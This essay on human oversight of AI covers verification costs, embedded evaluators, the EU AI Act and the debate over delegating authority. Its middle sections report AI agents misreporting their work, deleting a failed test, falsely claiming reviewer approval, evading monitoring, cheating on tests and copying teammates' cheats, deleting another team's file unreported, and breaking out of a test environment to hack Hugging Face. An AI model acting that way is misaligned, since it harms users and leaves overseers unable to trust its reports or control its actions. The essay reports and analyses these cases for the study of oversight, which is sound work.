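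One of the studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Since people with the AI scored 4 percentage points lower than the AI alone, they must have replaced at least 4 / 73, or 5.5%, of its right answers with wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To score 17 points higher than the AI alone, they must have corrected at least 17 / 27, or 63%, of its errors. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

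Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, although showing uncertainty helped a great deal in the mammography study presented in December 2026. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The comparison is also slightly biased against human-AI combinations, because it uses the better of the human and AI scores, which tends to be inflated by chance.

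The experiments also tested few alternatives to the human veto. Only three divided the work between people and the AI in advance, and these showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance. Pooling opinions may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of either kind alone. People and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. However, a hospital would need several doctors and several models for each case to get the full benefit.

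### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are easy to check once someone has found them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A chess player can check that an engine's sequence forces checkmate in three moves by trying each of the opponent's replies. But if the engine picks a quiet move as the best in the position, the player has to compare it with all the alternatives, which means redoing the engine's work.

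One failed test proves that a computer program has a fault, but passing any number of tests usually doesn't prove that it has none. Advice about the distant future is even harder to check, because the reviewer may have to wait years to find out whether it was right.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that ease of checking explains which AI products people adopted first. Users can check a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. Agents now do much longer jobs, and checking the work can take far longer than the agent took to do it.

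In a study by Jansen and colleagues (2025), eight language models collected data from thousands of psychology studies for use in meta-analyses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) reports that the models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points in under an hour, work that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable.

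A researcher can check a sample of the data points that the models extract. Suppose there are 260,000 points and she can check 40 an hour, the same rate at which a person could extract them. Checking a sample of 400 would take ten hours. If the models got 10% of the points wrong, the sample would let her estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But accuracy depends on the variable, so she needs a separate sample for each one. With 200 variables, that takes 2,000 hours, and she still hasn't corrected any errors outside the samples.

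A reviewer also can't save time by relying on an agent's account of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A programmer who read only the agents' summaries would have missed all this, but finding each case of serious misrepresentation would have required reading about 50 full sessions on average.

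These findings say what there is for a reviewer to catch, but not how much of it people do catch. The inequality needs both.

### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues base an economic theory on the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. They expect computing power and accumulated knowledge to keep lowering the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether a result was good. Tasks fall into four zones, depending on whether each cost is high or low.

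| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is dangerous because a company can profit from using unchecked work. Suppose an AI report costs $1 to produce and is worth $100 to a company. A thorough check costs $60. Without one, there is a 5% chance of an error that does $2,000 of damage. The company bears $500 of that damage, and other people bear the rest.

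- If the company pays for the check, it gains 100 − 1 − 60 = $39.
- If it skips the check, it gains 100 − 1 − 0.05 × 500 = $74 on average.
- Counting everyone's losses, skipping the check yields 100 − 1 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −$1.

The company therefore skips a check that would have been worth $40 to society as a whole. It would run the check if it were liable for all the damage, and Catalini and colleagues recommend rules that impose this liability.

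They conclude that the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check will keep widening. They base this on assumptions about the two costs, not on data about what companies spend on checking. The available measurements are much narrower, such as the hours spent on data extraction or the share of coding sessions with a false report.

The assumption that human time limits checking is also questionable, because software can check things too. For example, a program verified the proof of the four color theorem, though it only had to apply fixed rules of logic. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI to verify another creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated, but still 10% if they always missed the same errors.

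### Where the next checkers come from

People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so companies that automate entry-level jobs save money now but train fewer of the experts who could check the machines later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experienced workers help train their own replacements by recording what they know as data.

A decline in the number of people able to check a machine's work can take a long time to show. Suppose a profession has 1,000 such people. Each year 4% of them leave and 40 newcomers replace them. If employers cut the intake to ten a year, 970 checkers remain after one year and about 750 after ten. Replacements take years to train, and by then there are fewer people to teach them.

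So far this is mostly a prediction. It is consistent with the refusals of work placements among Quebec's translators and the drop in Polish doctors' results when they worked without AI, but neither measures what happens to a profession when its junior jobs disappear.

AI might also train people faster. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time it takes to master a skill. Chess and Go offer some support, since players improved by practising with machines, without needing a junior job. But a Go engine immediately estimates the value of every move, while a trainee lawyer or engineer may not get such clear feedback, especially in work that is hard to verify.

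### Checking whether the AI is pursuing the right aim

Chess is a poor guide to overseeing AI in one important respect. Everyone knows that an engine like Stockfish always aims to win, even when it chooses a bad move. Someone checking an AI agent's work has to ask both whether the agent succeeded and whether it was trying to do what the user wanted.

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A reviewer who only checked how much space was free would have approved the work.

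This example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test puts agents through 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. The table gives results for seven of the 20 models. The figures for Grok and the two Claude models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies the reviewer inequality, counting cheating as the error and assuming the reviewer corrects half of it.

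| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of honest runs she can spoil before she does harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 84% |

Almost any attentive reviewer would improve the results of Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-6.2 Astra, she could spoil only about one honest run in 250 before doing more harm than good. But if she only sends suspicious work back to be redone, her false alarms waste some time, while her catches may prevent serious harm. If missing a case of cheating is 50 times as bad as redoing an honest run, she can send back up to 20% of the honest runs and still do more good than harm.

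A model that rarely cheats on small tasks may also make people less careful with large ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposite worry, that models that cheat often will do more damage when more is at stake. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic research, cited by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

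Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it. The institute uses another language model to search the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. Its staff compared this monitor's results with cases they had found by hand, and treat its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

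When AI agents work in teams, catching a cheat may not be enough to stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect carried over to new problems, where agents cheated 70% of the time if the record they had seen earlier contained an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had been empty.

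The inequality assumes that a reviewer's work on one case doesn't change the machine's error rate on the next. Vaid's results suggest that it can when agents work in a team. A reviewer may have to reject the cheat and also remove it from the shared record.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A person doesn't have to outperform an AI to find out how a company trained it, which tests it failed or whether anyone acted on a warning. A chess arbiter can catch a grandmaster cheating with a phone without being able to beat him. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators do this kind of checking on company premises.

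Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo points out that this problem arose long before the final tests. Evaluators also want to see how models behave in ordinary use, because models may act differently when they recognise a test.

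On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

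Those redactions can remove important evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions, which they could not have discovered on their own, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

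OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.
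- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company has delivered less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators can't read the staff's internal messages and that only two of the evaluator groups seem able to talk to employees. She argues that conversations with colleagues help evaluators find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

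The evaluators have little time and depend on the company they are checking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish those results but will give them to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

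## Which decisions about AI do people keep for themselves?

A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon is right to recommend. The surgeon knows more about the operation, but the patient decides because it is her body. Competence, the ability to decide well, is therefore different from authority, the right to decide. Evidence that a machine decides better than people doesn't settle who should decide, although it does mean that people can expect worse decisions if they keep making them themselves.

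Schneier gives the example of one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. A program could work out which noise limit would upset the fewest people, but someone first has to decide whether a spoiled party matters as much as a lost night's sleep. He suggests that people could set such rules and machines could apply them, sending hard cases back to people.

People might want to keep authority over AI in five ways:

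- Setting aims: deciding what a system is for, and what it may not do to get there.
- Permitting release: deciding whether a developer may use a system or offer it to others.
- Hearing appeals: reconsidering a result when the person it affects objects.
- Halting a system: stopping it, for an hour or for good.
- Answering for harm: explaining what went wrong, paying compensation and accepting punishment. This is more a duty than a choice.

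None of these requires a person to do the system's task better than the system does, but they do require some knowledge. A minister, for example, has only formal authority over a system if she can't find out whether it is pursuing the aim she set.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written some of these powers into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help judges. The company that develops such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

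- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under the EU AI Act, how much human oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

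Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this double check for police and border authorities. Vara's view that it can meet the Act by monitoring each screening site's overall results is therefore at least arguable.

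These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in eight categories, 16 months later than planned. The duties, including human oversight, are unchanged. The remaining high-risk rules follow in August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

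The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed the deadline. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint, since a later deadline doesn't make overseers better at their jobs.

Article 14 also applies only to systems in use for particular purposes. It gives nobody the power to decide whether a company should train a more capable model or use one internally, which politicians and executives were arguing about in the autumn of 2026.

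### A prime minister and a pope

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

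- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Nobody knows how to guarantee the first half of the first guardrail. A day earlier, the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Until that changes, the compact depends on people noticing trouble and being able to intervene.

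Burnham's principle covers AI systems in general. A month before Burnham spoke, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that people must never delegate decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). The English text in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) requires "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of these decisions. The pope's examples were putting a person on a target list or in a border control database, which risks reducing that person to a data point.

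He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because people who suffer harm would then face "a faceless entity". That objection doesn't depend on how many mistakes the system makes. A border system with a lower error rate than any official would still wrongly detain some travellers, and those travellers would need a person accountable to them.

The table compares how far each text covers the five kinds of authority.

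| Authority | Article 14 | Manchester Compact | Leo XIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Not covered | AI should do what people want | People should ask what purpose AI serves |
| Permitting release | Not covered | Experts check developers, with no stated power to refuse | People should reject some applications |
| Hearing appeals | An overseer can reverse a result, but nobody has a right to ask her to | Not covered | People should be able to challenge decisions |
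| Halting a system | Stop button or similar | People can step in | Not mentioned separately |
| Answering for harm | Not covered | Developers report incidents | Remedies for harm, no legal personhood for AI |

Other parts of the AI Act fill some of the gaps, such as by letting a person demand an explanation of certain decisions that a high-risk system helped to make. The compact would give governments more information, but its outline doesn't say who could stop a developer whose risk management the experts found inadequate. Leo asked for the most but has no regulator to carry out his requests. He called the lack of institutions that could put such principles into practice perhaps the most urgent problem.

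### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people in the industry doubt that humans should keep all this authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). She relied on unnamed people's accounts of internal discussions and on public remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

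Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its report.

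The positions are closer than the headlines suggest. According to Mills, Amodei had also distinguished authority from competence, saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei's line between governing and completing a task is hard to apply. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A program could complete this task from beginning to end, but deciding who gets what is also a large part of governing. Weapons raise the same difficulty. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, while Leo wants states to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

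Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Keeping to such a limit would change a company's products, because the company would have to give up capabilities it could sell. But OpenAI has made large promises about control before. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a process for doing so.

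Some people in the AI industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI lab who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. The belief that a handover is inevitable is a prediction, and it gives people who could still prevent one no reason to want it.

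### The case for delegation and the case against

The best argument for delegating decisions to machines is that bad decisions harm people. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and self-driving cars would kill 200. A law that kept people at the wheel would cause 800 more deaths a year. Many of the dead would be pedestrians and passengers, who gain nothing from a driver's freedom to drive. Refusing to delegate can therefore be unethical as well as inefficient, and the same reasoning could apply to preventing disasters or choosing medical treatments.

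Delegating can also be a way to use authority. A parliament may give its central bank an inflation target and let it set interest rates, while keeping the power to change the target. A group that loses power doesn't necessarily end up worse off. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their political power as industry grew, and many of their descendants live more comfortably than their ancestors did.

But the car example depends on an agreed measure of success. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, and anyone can count them. If an AI set immigration policy, people could count arrivals, jobs and crimes, but they would still disagree about how much each should matter. Whoever decided that would be making the policy, and an AI that decided it would be governing in Amodei's sense, even if a parliament had asked it to.

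Giving power to an AI is comparable to giving it to a central bank only if people can take it back. A parliament can replace its central bankers because they have no means of resisting and other economists can do the work. People could take power back from an AI only if it didn't resist being overruled, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and if enough people could still do its work. They would also need influence over their own government. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably content, but it would have less reason to if it depended on taxes from AI companies instead.

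Delay also does irreversible harm, such as the 800 people killed in a year of waiting. So the case for delegation is strong where people agree on what counts as success, can measure it and can withdraw the power if results get worse. It is weak for any power that people couldn't take back, however good the AI's early results were, because results under supervision don't show what a system would do once nobody could overrule it.

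People could also lose control without deciding to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Elected officials might still sign every decision without being able to judge it.

### Two objections to mandatory oversight

Laws often respond to such fears by requiring a human overseer. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can make matters worse. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting and correcting a wrong prediction. Yet an agency can point to the overseer as a reason to trust a faulty system that it might otherwise have had to abandon.

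Suppose a benefits office uses a program that wrongly flags some honest claimants as frauds. If an official reviews every case, the office can point to her review instead of defending the program's error rate, even if she almost always agrees with the program because she has no information that the program lacks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but that awareness won't give her any new information.

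Madeleine Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such overseers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing because of automation. The pilots got much of the blame, although other people had designed the system that left them unprepared. Some of the translators who check machine drafts described themselves as "scapegoats" for the same reason.

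These objections count against appointing an overseer and doing nothing else. They are much weaker if she has enough time, information and power, and if the institution takes responsibility for the system.

Time is the easiest to check. An official who must approve 600 cases in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, and Article 26 mentions only the "necessary support". A regulator could compare an office's caseload with the time a careful review takes, without knowing how the program works.

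The overseer also needs information that the system lacks or handles badly. In the benefits office, she could get it by calling the claimant. She also has to learn how her past decisions turned out, or she can't tell whether she is correcting the system's errors or adding her own.

If a manager counts halts against an operator, she will hesitate to stop the system, and her power to do so means little. Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. If a program makes 100 decisions a minute and runs for half an hour before anyone notices a fault, there are 3,000 decisions to review, so the people affected also need a way to appeal.

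Making the institution responsible addresses Elish's concern most directly. If the office has to compensate claimants whatever its overseer did, it can't shift the cost to her, and it has a reason to give her the time and information she needs. Green would go further and require the agency, before using the system, to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan. If no form of oversight worked, the agency would have to do without the system or openly defend using one that nobody can correct.

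### What the earlier cases suggest

No one has tested how these kinds of authority will fare as AI improves. What follows is an inference from loose comparisons with chess, radiology, translation and the other fields.

Line-by-line approval looks hard to sustain. It takes more human time as output grows, and it catches fewer errors as the machine makes fewer. Institutions therefore have a reason to drop it once results are good enough without it, as the Swedish trial did with most second readings of mammograms. Where a rule still requires approval, the work can shrink to a quick check and a signature, as it has for some certified translations.

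People seem more likely to keep the authority to set aims and the responsibility for results, because neither depends on people being better at the task. FIDE, the international chess federation, decides what counts as a legal game, however strong chess engines become. Medicare decides which scan readings it will pay for, though it doesn't read scans itself.

Catalini and colleagues expect a similar division of labour, in which people specify what they want, machines do the work, and people verify it and take on the financial risk. They call this a "sandwich" and consider it fragile, because fewer people are left to answer for the results, and each has more to cover. They also treat alignment (keeping an AI's behaviour in line with what people intend) as maintenance that never ends. If they are right, someone has to keep checking a system after setting its aims, though they could examine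 samples and outcomes instead of every line.

Liability can give a company or insurer a reason to pay for that checking, even if no law requires a person to do it, because whoever has to cover all the harm saves money by preventing it. This works only for harm that someone can trace to the system and that the insurer can afford to cover, so it doesn't work for the worst disasters.

### Who could enforce it

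A chess federation can exclude engines because it controls entry to its own events, and engines running elsewhere don't affect those matches. No single body controls who can develop AI, and a developer that breaks the rules could harm people everywhere, including those whose governments and companies followed the rules.

This makes near-universal compliance both necessary and hard to achieve. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of obeying a rule against it. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 20 developers, it is about 36%. Real developers watch each other, so one that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat too. Inspections that everyone trusts would make all of them more likely to comply.

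The Manchester Compact would at least involve the United States and China, which belong to the G20 and are home to most of the leading developers. But G20 declarations don't bind member countries, and so far Burnham has only asked the companies to be transparent. The EU can keep a product off its market, but it can't easily stop a company elsewhere from training a model.

Countries can do some of this alone. Medicare's payment rule, for example, works without an inspector in every hospital. Public buyers and insurers could likewise refuse to deal with developers that won't accept outside checks or pay for harm. These measures work mainly through a company's customers, so they put less pressure on the company over a model it uses only internally. Courts can still hold the company liable for what such a model does, but only after the model has harmed someone, as OpenAI's agents did when they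 broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.
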